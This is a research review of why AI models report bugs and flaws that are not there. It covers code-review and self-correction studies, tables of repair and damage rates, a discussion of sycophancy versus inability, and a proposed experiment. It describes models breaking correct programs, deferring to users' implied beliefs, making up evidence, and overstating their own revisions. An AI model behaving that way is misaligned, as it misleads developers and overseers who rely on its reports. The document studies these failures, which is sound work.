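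GPT-5.2 was also more likely to report a vulnerability when the author was more impressive, the reverse of what one might expect. Likewise, it flagged fewer vulnerable functions when told that an automated analysis had already marked them vulnerable. Claude's average barely changed with the author's reputation because opposite changes cancelled out. With the senior engineer as author, it missed 12 flaws that it found with the junior developer, but it also found 15 others that it had missed. Only the framing of the task moved all eight models in the same direction.

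Context changed the hit rate more for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state, such as a possible division by zero, than for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. When the author's stated reputation varied, the average gap in hit rate was 17 points for the first group and 9 for the second. A shift in the threshold for reporting a flaw would produce this difference, because it changes the verdict only on items whose evidence lies near the threshold.

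It may be reasonable for a model to use such context. Junior developers may well write more vulnerable code, and a reviewer who expects more flaws has good reason to lower the threshold for reporting them. A lower threshold produces more false alarms even when lowering it is sensible. Shahriar and colleagues overlook this when they argue that a model using the information properly would inspect the code more closely, which should not produce more false alarms. Their stronger evidence is that the models invented explanations, and that the framing of the task had the largest effect although it gave them no information about the code. Even so, a request for "potential violations" can fairly be read as asking for less certain findings. A model that reports more of them may be doing what the user asked, but it should present them as possibilities.

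### Claims that a model can check

Vague cues act more like a volume knob than specific ones do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes about particular operations in a function, as if from an analysis program. Some notes falsely said that a vulnerable function had the safety check it was missing, and others that a repaired function was missing a check it had. They compared the models' verdicts with the ones the same models gave when shown true notes about the same operations.

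The false assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions by up to 19 points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and in some they raised it. One DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. Liu and Gao attribute this to the alarm directing the model to a particular line, where it found the check that was supposedly missing. The models also disputed false alarms in writing far more often than false assurances.

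If the notes had only moved a threshold, verdicts should have shifted about as much towards false alarms as towards false assurances, but the average shift towards the false assurances was 16 percentage points larger. So telling a reviewer that "line 40 does not check the length" is quite different from telling it that "an automated analysis marked this code vulnerable", even if both are false, because the model can look at line 40. However, Liu and Gao designed their false notes so that anyone could refute them by reading the function, and a claim about code the model can't see might work more like a vague cue.

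The same experiments tested one DeepSeek model with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. Without notes, turning this mode on raised the hit rate from 45% to 78% and the false alarm rate from roughly 27% to 60%. Here too, the model reported problems more often without getting much better at telling the two versions of a function apart.

### Requests that assume a flaw

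"Find the bug in this function" presupposes that there is a bug, so someone who answers "there isn't one" has to reject part of the request. "No" is a complete answer to "Is there a bug in this function?" "List the five worst problems" presupposes even more, that there are at least five problems.

People are sensitive to the same distinction. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment in which 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered questions about it. Half the students got questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half got questions like "Did you see the broken headlight?" Students were more likely to report seeing things that were not in the film when the question used "the".

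Even "is there a bug?" is not completely neutral, because it mentions only one of the two possibilities. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) make this point about yes-or-no questions in general in *FramingQA*. They tested nine open-weight models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics and found that a model could be accurate on average yet rarely answer every phrasing of the same question correctly. They distinguish this from sycophancy because the model may be reasoning from an assumption in the question, without any pressure to please the person who asked. A request can at least state both possibilities, as one prompt in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) does by stating that a program "may or may not contain bugs" before asking whether there is one.

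The wording of a request can also lead models to miss real problems. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked models to detect code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function, using requests that assumed the code was fine. One request stated that an analysis tool had given no warnings, so the smell was "definitely absent", and asked the model to rate its severity as "none" to match. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, mostly complied. When the smell was an overlong function, Llama found 4% of the real cases and Qwen found none.

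Fahad and colleagues then described the user's statement as an unverified claim in the request. The model had to go through a checklist of evidence in the code before reaching a verdict. Llama's hit rate on overlong functions rose to 56% and Qwen's to 63%.

This doesn't prove that the models believed the false premise, because the original request also told them which answer to give. The new request removed that instruction and added a checklist and a warning, and any of these changes could have caused the improvement. The models were still unreliable with the new request. When Qwen looked for data classes (classes that store data but do little else), its precision was 18%, about the same as flagging code at random.

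No request in that study falsely assumed that a smell was present, which is the kind of request that would lead a model to invent problems. The nearest evidence comes from Shahriar and colleagues, who compared requests to verify compliance and requests to identify violations. Every model raised more false alarms when asked to identify violations.

Telling a model to question a request's assumptions can lead it to reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied factual questions, some of which contained a false assumption. Models that simply answered rarely objected to the false assumptions. Methods that made models check each assumption first caught many more, but also led them to reject true assumptions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions about cancer without outside sources, it rejected 93% of the false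 ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simpler questions about people and places, it accepted 74% of the true ones.

The better method therefore depends on how often the assumption is false. Wang and colleagues found a false assumption in about 13% of a sample of 100 real user questions, and at that rate simply answering gave the best overall results. They did not test code, but the same reasoning should apply. A developer who asks for the bug after a test has failed is usually right that there is one, and a model told to doubt that might dismiss a real fault. When nobody has reason to suspect the code, asking whether it has a bug is safer than asking for the bug.

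## What happens when a model is asked to look again?

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models improve their answers by criticising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this holds when nobody tells the model if its first answer was right. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer, and then asked the question again with the review included in the prompt. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review the answer and "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 a fairer instruction, which was to assume that the answer could be correct or incorrect and to report any serious problems.

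The table shows accuracy for the first answer, after one review and after two.

| Model | School maths problems | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

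Every model was less accurate after looking again than it was at first. The large drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could not be chance, but the smaller ones could, since all the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set. Huang and colleagues tried two other wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and neither raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

Accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When Huang and colleagues stopped the review as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on maths and 89.7% on common sense. This method makes reviewing look more effective than it is, because right answers are never changed and wrong ones get another try, and a second guess at a multiple-choice question may be right by luck.

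These figures don't show that the models changed their answers because of invented problems. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, has more direct evidence. Across five models without a reasoning mode, self-review worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the changes from right to wrong, the model had criticised its correct answer for a problem that wasn't there.

Huang and colleagues left open the possibility that models can revise their work. They pointed to experiments in which models fixed more code after seeing what happened when it ran, and checked facts and sums better with search engines and calculators. A failed test gives a model evidence about the code that an instruction to find problems does not.

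### Repairing and damaging programs

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* follows the same process over many rounds of bug-fixing. The researchers chose 20 problems from programming competitions and 40 submitted C++ programs for each, some correct and some faulty. A model looked for bugs in a program and changed it, then received the changed program with no record of earlier rounds. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct. The two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, are small. They could not run the code and were not told what problem it was supposed to solve.

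The repair rate is the chance that one round turns a faulty program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance of the reverse. In one version of the experiment, the model could in each round either make a single edit to fix the most important bug or answer "None". The table gives the rates for Gemini at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. The last column is explained below.

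| Type of edit | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even share of faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edit | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 83% |
| Single edit | Faulty | 0.023 | 0.261 | 92% |
| Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 80% |
| Whole file | Faulty | 0.101 | 0.073 | 42% |

In the first row, a round of single edits broke 29% of the correct programs and repaired 6% of the faulty ones. All of these programs had started out correct, so the faulty ones were programs that Gemini itself had broken. The 29% figure understates how often Gemini invented bugs, because it doesn't count unnecessary edits that left the program working.

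Gemini did less damage when it rewrote the whole file than when it made single edits. The researchers suggest that a full rewrite keeps the program's logic consistent, while a single edit may need a matching change elsewhere. They also speculate that a model has one preferred way of writing a given program, which a full rewrite would produce at once, leaving the model little to flag afterwards. Even so, damage exceeded repair in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, type of edit, temperature and starting state. The exception was Gemini rewriting faulty programs at temperature zero.

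Single edits also led to more cycles, in which the model makes a change and later undoes it. In one example, a program used the expression `l - k + 1`. Gemini reported `l - k` as an error, although it was not in the program, and gave `l - k + 1` as the correct length. It then replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k`. In the next round it reported `l - k + 1` as an error, although it was no longer there, and put it back. With no memory of earlier rounds, it would repeat these two edits forever. Some cycles alternate between a correct and a faulty program, so whether the final program is correct depends on when somebody stops the loop.

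### When does another pass help?

Another pass helps only if it repairs more programs than it breaks, which depends on how many were faulty to begin with. Suppose that a share p of a collection is faulty. With the rates in the first row, one pass repairs 0.062 × p of the collection and breaks 0.293 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 0.293 / (0.293 + 0.062) ≈ 0.83

So a pass increases the number of correct programs only if more than about 83% of the programs are faulty to begin with. If 500 of 1,000 programs were faulty, one pass would repair 31 and break about 147, leaving roughly 385 correct programs instead of 500.

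A simple two-state model shows what would happen over many passes. Each program is either correct or faulty, and the two rates never change. If A is the share of correct programs before a pass, the share afterwards is

A × (1 − damage rate) + (1 − A) × repair rate

Repeating this brings the share of correct programs closer to repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate), or about 17% here. If every program started out correct, 71% would be correct after one pass, 52% after two and 27% after five. If every program started out faulty, the share would rise towards the same 17%.

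*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for models that repeatedly revise their answers. Using rates estimated from a single round, the formula predicted the accuracy of eight older models over five rounds fairly closely.

The bug-fixing experiment fits the two-state model less well, because its rates vary with the starting state. The repair rate in the first row comes from programs that Gemini had broken itself. Gemini had more trouble repairing faulty programs that people had submitted, and using the repair rate for those programs, 0.023, raises the break-even share from 83% to 93%. The published rates also average over all rounds, so the rates in the first round may differ from those in later ones.

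The two-state model also treats all programs as equally fragile. At temperature zero, a program that gets a null report once should get the same report on every later pass, and so never be changed again. If enough correct programs got null reports early, the loop would never reach 17%. The 83% is a rough guide to a single pass, and the 17% illustrates where constant rates would lead.

### Do newer and reasoning models do better?

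Newer models can revise their answers with much less damage, especially when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that involve setting each variable to true or false so that a formula comes out true. Such puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its solutions, its accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and it didn't make any correct solution wrong.

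The same model did badly on other tasks. In Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

The break-even calculation explains why results vary so much. Zhang (2026) applied the same reasoning to 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* The next table combines some of Zhang's results with some from Stav and colleagues, with rates and break-even shares calculated from their counts.

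| Model and task | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even share wrong | Actual share wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 19% | 35% | 35% | 83% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 5% | 35% | 13% | 11% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 4% | 48% | 8% | 20% | +6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 38% | 20% | 66% | 65% | −0.5 |
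| Gemini 3 Pro, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 3% | 25% | 12% | 16% | +1.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because so few of its first answers were right. Its initial accuracy of 17% on school maths is surprisingly low for this model, so the second pass may partly have made up for a poor first prompt. Haiku abandoned more than a third of its correct answers, even though its accuracy barely changed.

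Across all of Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang also compared five wordings of the request to revise on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. When the wording pushed models harder to switch answers, the extra changes introduced more errors than they corrected.

The two models in the table that were trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Gemini 3 Pro, have the lowest damage rates, perhaps partly because such models already review their work before answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For the models that already reviewed their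 work, an additional check by the same model gained almost nothing.

These models are also prone to missing real errors. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a closely related model, and were more useful for checking solutions from other model families. *First Try Matters* (2025) similarly finds that when reasoning models reconsider an answer, they mostly confirm it.

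Reasoning models sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one as they continue reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 competition maths problems that a model solved with a short limit on its reasoning but got wrong with a longer one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer. On one counting problem, it found the correct answer of 220, then reasoned that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

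None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably do less damage, but the clinical audit described earlier shows that at least one of them still over-reports problems.

### When should the loop stop?

Automated bug-fixers often run until they find nothing more to fix. This works only if the model can report no problems when the work is sound. In the clinical audit, GPT-6 Astra returned an empty list in 3 of 24 runs on sound models. At that rate, a bug-fixing loop would need eight passes on average to get one empty list, even if the work was sound from the start. In each of the seven earlier passes, the model could change something that was already correct.

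Telling a model that it may report no problems is not enough, since both the audit and the single-edit experiment did so. Training a critic to use that option is a separate problem. Making a model less likely to judge code buggy doesn't solve it either. When the researchers damped Qwen's internal signal for "buggy code", the model broke no correct programs but repaired no faulty ones.

A loop can also stop too early. In Heelan's test, o3 reported no bug in 66 of 100 runs on code that contained a serious one. If runs are independent, two in a row would both report no bug about 44% of the time.

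*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a loop that did end with a report of no defects. Claude agents checked about 7,000 lines of instructions for an automated system, and between rounds Calboreanu fixed the defects they found. Over nine rounds, the agents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Most were inconsistencies, such as two files using different names for the same field, which are easy to confirm by looking at both files. The count went up and down partly because the agents compared more files at once in later rounds.

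Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends waiting for two in a row. This takes few passes if false alarms are rare. A reviewer that raises a false alarm on 5% of passes over sound work would need about 2.2 passes on average, but at the clinical audit's false-alarm rate it would need 72.

Some models seem much more willing to stop than others. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions until they decided that no further change was worthwhile. Two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine runs, and it did not stop in another that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds. It described its revisions as significant improvements, but in 20 blind comparisons of answers produced before and after a revision, the judge showed no reliable preference. Instructions have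 no test suite to show whether they need another change, so these results measure willingness to stop more than judgment.

A second model can check a first model's report that it found no problems. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer examines a program and a critic examines the review, and the program passes if they immediately agree that it has no flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, this method solved 87% of 105 programming tasks, compared with 77% for both a single attempt and ordinary self-review. But when Qiu and Gill used the same pair to review real code changes, the critic sometimes endorsed the reviewer's speculative complaints and once dropped a real bug after a confident but unsupported reply. Results improved when they required both sides to cite code.

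Another possible rule is to stop once the changes become very small, which *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes for text. This would end the `l - k` cycle but might leave the program in either state. A loop that stores earlier versions could at least detect the cycle and flag the line that keeps changing for someone to check.

When tests are available, they are a better basis for deciding when to stop. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes a loop that runs security and functional tests after every change, up to a fixed number of rounds. The loop worked best when the bug report gave a precise location and the repair stayed local. Vague reports led to sprawling edits, and later rounds had to undo the side effects.

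## Is over-reporting sycophancy, or does the model believe what it reports?

When a model asked to find a bug reports one that isn't there, it may be telling the user what they seem to want to hear, or it may have misjudged the code. Better wording or incentives could stop a model from trying to please the user, but a model that misjudges the code needs more skill or a way to run tests.

Saying that a model "believes" a report is shorthand here for the model giving the same verdict however someone asks, even when a false report would gain it nothing.

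### What have studies of sycophancy measured?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for sycophancy, which they defined as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one test, the assistants commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems. Their feedback was more positive when the user said they really liked the text, and more negative when the user said they really disliked it, than when the user gave no opinion. In another test, the assistant answered a question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

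A model that makes a false admission of that kind is inventing a problem in its own work. But the user had expressed an opinion in both tests, and most later studies have also tested whether the model agrees with something the user says. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) took 1,302 multiple-choice questions and added a supposed expert's confident claim that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong answer in 4% of cases, GPT-4 in 80%, and a very small Qwen model in 94%.

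Users can also want something without saying so. A person who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that they didn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit community that judges personal conflicts, choosing posts whose writers the community had found to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

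In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers. Of these, 44 covered models giving up a correct answer in favour of a user's error, and only 11 covered subtler accommodation on questions with a right answer, such as going along with a flawed premise. Results depend heavily on the test used, with Gemini ranking as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours count.

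### Does inventing a flaw on request count?

"Find the bug in this function" doesn't state a belief, though it implies one. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition that covers implied beliefs. They call a response sycophantic if it meets three conditions:

- The user gives a cue, which can be a leading question.
- The response shifts towards that cue.
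- The shift makes the response less faithful to the evidence.

The function `count_negatives` is correct. Suppose a model says so when asked whether the function works, but reports an off-by-one error when asked to find the bug. The request to find the bug is the cue, the changed verdict is the shift, and the new verdict is false, so the response is sycophantic. If the model reports the same error in both cases, there is no shift, and under the rule the report is an ordinary mistake.

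One objection to calling over-reporting sycophancy is that the word assumes a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it traditionally means insincere flattery for personal gain. A false alarm is also an odd kind of flattery, since most developers would be glad to hear that their code has no bugs. A model that lists five problems because the request said "five" may just be following the instruction too literally. Or it may take the request as evidence that something is wrong, which is often reasonable.

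Ye and colleagues avoid the question of motive by treating sycophancy as a pattern in what models write. This makes the label easier to apply, but the label then doesn't explain why a model behaves that way. Similar answers can also have different causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three supposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the models' answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the models' internal activity from the 14th layer onward separated the modes perfectly. Reading more transcripts may therefore not show why a model over-reports.

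The label "sycophancy" seems most useful for the additional false reports that a cue produces. Their share of all false reports varies widely between models. In Jin and Chen's experiment on HumanEval, nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's false rejections under the longest request were on top of those it made when asked only for a verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was under a third. Even these additional rejections may not be sycophancy if the models took the request as a call for a stricter review.

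### Four explanations

Four explanations for over-reporting make different predictions:

- **Deference.** The model reports what the user seems to expect or want.
- **Imitation.** The model learned from reviews written by people, which nearly always contain complaints, so it produces complaints whenever a text looks like a review.
- **Inability.** The model can't check the work well enough, and its false reports are honest errors.
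- **A trained threshold.** Training rewarded the model for finding flaws more than it penalised false alarms, so the model reports flaws on slight evidence.

| Explanation | Neutral question about sound work | User hopes the work is good | User will not see the answer | Work is easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Few false reports | Fewer false reports, more missed flaws | Less influence from the user's wishes | Little change |
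| Imitation | Many, if the task resembles a review | Depends on how people write in such cases | No change | Little change |
| Inability | Many | No change | No change | Far fewer false reports |
| Trained threshold | Many | No change, unless training also rewarded agreement | No change | Fewer, but still more false reports than misses |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a model that can't check the work will have many doubtful cases, and if its threshold for reporting is low, it will report them.

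### How much does deference explain?

Deference can't be the whole explanation, because models invent problems without any hint from the user. Jin and Chen's shortest request was "Does the code meet the requirement?" If that wording favours either answer, it probably favours "yes". Every model they tested still rejected at least a quarter of the correct HumanEval programs.

But deference, unlike inability, explains why a model would judge the same poem more kindly when the user likes it. The feedback that Sharma and colleagues collected was kinder when users said they liked the work and harsher when they said they disliked it, and the models in the Reddit test excused people whom human readers had blamed. A general habit of finding fault wouldn't produce these results. However, judging a poem or a quarrel is more subjective than judging a program, and the assistants in the feedback test date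 from 2023.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took factual questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed this claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. The researchers argue that much of what looks like sycophancy is a general tendency to revise answers when given new information, even information that deserves little weight.

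To test this, they told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both conditions, which is evidence against simple approval-seeking as the explanation. But they also told the models in both conditions that scores depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any incentive to please the user.

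Models that defer less to users can also reject good suggestions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, counting both correct and incorrect suggestions. It also adopted answers from more credible sources much less often (27% against 98%). In two small open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported deference to users. The models deferred less, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. A critic that has learned to ignore its user might likewise ignore a useful remark about where a program fails.

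It is unclear how far these findings apply to reviews. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work.

### Imitation and later training

The imitation explanation predicts that a model will over-report before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Researchers can test such predictions on base models, which have only learned to predict text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models, including base models and the assistants developers made from them.

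One study measured how far a claim in the prompt shifted the probability of each answer, as well as whether the final answer changed, because a model that starts out more certain may change its answer less often even if the claim influences it just as much. Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from an unreliable source. But when the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers. Every assistant abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two were equally certain to begin with.

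So learning to predict text is enough to make a model follow hints, but the habit of admitting errors when a user objects without giving a reason comes mostly from later training. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so their results may not apply to code review. A more direct test of imitation would give a base model the start of a review of a correct program and count the complaints it writes as it continues the review.

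The complaints offer a little evidence that models are not imitating human reviewers. Reviewers often raise stock objections such as unhandled edge cases, but these were uncommon among the reasons collected by Jin and Chen. The narrow question they asked may have discouraged such objections, however.

### Inability and the threshold

Models often misjudge whether code is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan and İçöz, 2025) tested two models on 492 AI-written pieces of code of varying correctness, along with descriptions of the problems the code was meant to solve. GPT-4o judged correctness accurately 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. A reviewer that is wrong this often will report many false problems even if it is not being sycophantic.

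The clinical audit suggests that difficulty still matters for a much stronger model. The request was the same for every kind of problem, but GPT-6 Astra's reports were far more often false for the kinds that are harder to verify. We would expect this difference if the model was unable to tell whether a problem was real, but not if it was deferring to the user.

Yet inability alone doesn't explain why the errors are so lopsided. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict on HumanEval, its error rates were 26% for false alarms and 2% for missed bugs. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.6 and a threshold, c, of about −0.67, which indicates a clear bias towards reporting a fault. With the same d′ and a threshold of zero, both error rates would have been about 10%.

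By this estimate, about 10 percentage points of GPT-4o's 73% false rejection rate come from limited ability and about 16 from a low threshold. Asking for an explanation and a fix added the other 47. The split between ability and threshold is approximate because it depends on the bell-curve assumption and on only four missed bugs.

The low threshold could come from training or from imitation, and wording can lower it further. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and an impossible one. They first asked models to label each problem as solved or "cannot solve". Later they retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more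 of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones. One would expect both changes if the new wording mainly lowered the threshold.

The evidence best fits a combination of limited ability and a low threshold for reporting problems, which the request can lower further. The request may have this effect partly because the model defers to the user, but taking the instruction literally would have a similar effect.

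### Does the model know better?

A model could have enough information to recognise sound work and still report a flaw in it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compare what a model can judge with what it can explain. The researchers trained OpenAI models to summarise a text on a given topic, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. The same model learned all three tasks, so differences between the results could not be due to one model knowing more than another.

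They measured each ability by the quality of the answers it led to:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own judgement of which was less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by comparing the model's critiques of them. People assessed whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

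In a made-up example, 50% of single answers are flawless. The share rises to 60% when the model chooses by its own judgement, but only to 55% when its critiques guide the choice. The gap between discrimination and critique is then 5 percentage points. Such a gap suggests that the model can tell that some answers are poor but cannot say why.

On summaries, discrimination beat critique, and the gap did not appear to shrink as models became more capable. Discrimination also did better on true-or-false logic puzzles like those described earlier, but critique did better on addition and on RACE, a reading test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

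Part of the gap may also exist because the model recognised the style of a human writer whose summaries tended to be poor. That would help it choose between summaries without revealing any particular flaw. People checked the critiques and discarded complaints they recognised as invalid, so the gap mostly reflects real flaws that the model failed to name, not invented ones.

The same experiments did include a setting that can produce invented problems. The model had to write a critique even if the answer was perfect, and separately had to say, yes or no, whether the answer had any flaws. If a model says no but names a flaw when forced to, its critique contradicts its own judgement.

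Later work has found other ways that models contradict themselves. GPT-4o sometimes rejected code that it then described as correct. Yang and Wang found the opposite problem, that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) studied requests that take a claim for granted, ranging from questions that hint at a belief to demands for an article with evidence for it. They read 240 answers in which two reasoning models supported false claims, along with the reasoning before each answer. The models had expressed uncertainty in 57% of these cases. In 43%, they presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% they made up evidence. Almost all of the fabrication occurred when the request asked for an article or demanded evidence.

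This is probably the closest parallel to demanding that a model find bugs in sound code. It shows that models can write more confidently than their reasoning supports, but a model can be uncertain about a claim without knowing that it is false. A model that makes up a reference may also be unable to tell it from one it has seen.

### A "buggy code" signal inside Qwen2.5-7B

Researchers can also look inside a model. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* reports a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-7B that goes with judging code to be buggy. The researchers found it in four steps:

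1. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and had it answer only "Y" or "N".
2. They kept the programs on which the model gave one answer a probability above 90%.
3. For each of these programs, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, at the end of the prompt.
4. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

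direction = average activations for "Y" − average activations for "N"

They did this at every layer of the model. From about layer 19 onward, the direction separated the two groups of programs almost perfectly. At layers 19 to 22, it was no more similar to the model's internal difference between writing "Y" and writing "N" than a random direction would be, so it seems to represent more than the choice of letter.

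The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction at layer 22 while it worked. Subtracting half the direction stopped all edits in the bug-fixing loop, both harmful and useful. Adding it had the opposite effect. The model then wrote that a correct program that only prints "Hello, World!" "is correct and contains a bug", and blamed a deprecated namespace.

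The experiment shows that this internal signal affects whether Qwen reports a bug. But the researchers identified the signal using Qwen's own verdicts, so it separates programs Qwen calls buggy from those it calls sound, whether or not Qwen is right. If the signal is active on a correct program, that fits a sincere error and doesn't show that Qwen has recognised the program as sound and is concealing this. The experiment also doesn't rule out deference under other requests, because its prompts were neutral and gave Qwen little to defer to.

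To search for hidden knowledge, researchers would need a second direction, based on whether programs pass their tests rather than on what the model says about them. They could then check whether this direction correctly classifies the sound programs that the model rejects. If it does, the model contains information that its verdicts don't reflect, though it may be failing to use that information rather than concealing it.

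### How could an experiment separate error from deference?

An experiment could use several hundred sound programs and as many with planted flaws. Each request would start a new session, and the researchers would vary three things independently:

- **The user's wish.** The user hopes the program is sound, hopes it has a bug, or says nothing. Yao and colleagues used a similar line, in which the user hopes for a certain answer "for reasons of my own". A hope of this kind gives the model no evidence about the code.
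- **The instruction.** The request asks for any bugs, or for exactly one.
- **The audience.** The user will see and rate the answer, or only a private grader who penalises false reports will see it.

If the model over-reports out of deference, false alarms should rise when the user hopes for a bug and fall when the user hopes for none. The user's hopes should have less effect when only the grader sees the answer. If the model is following instructions too literally, false alarms should rise when the request demands exactly one bug, whatever the user hopes. If the model can't judge the code, none of these changes should affect the false alarm rate much.

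To test whether the model stands by its reports, the researchers could ask it in a new session whether each reported flaw was real. They would penalize both kinds of mistake equally. If the model often rejected its own false reports, that would suggest the original request had led it to report more than it could support. Since a claim in the prompt can sway a model, the question should present both the claim and its denial. The researchers would also need to include true reports from the flawed programs, in case the model simply rejects everything.

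Researchers would need about 290 sound programs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false alarms from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would probably be enough if every condition used the same programs.

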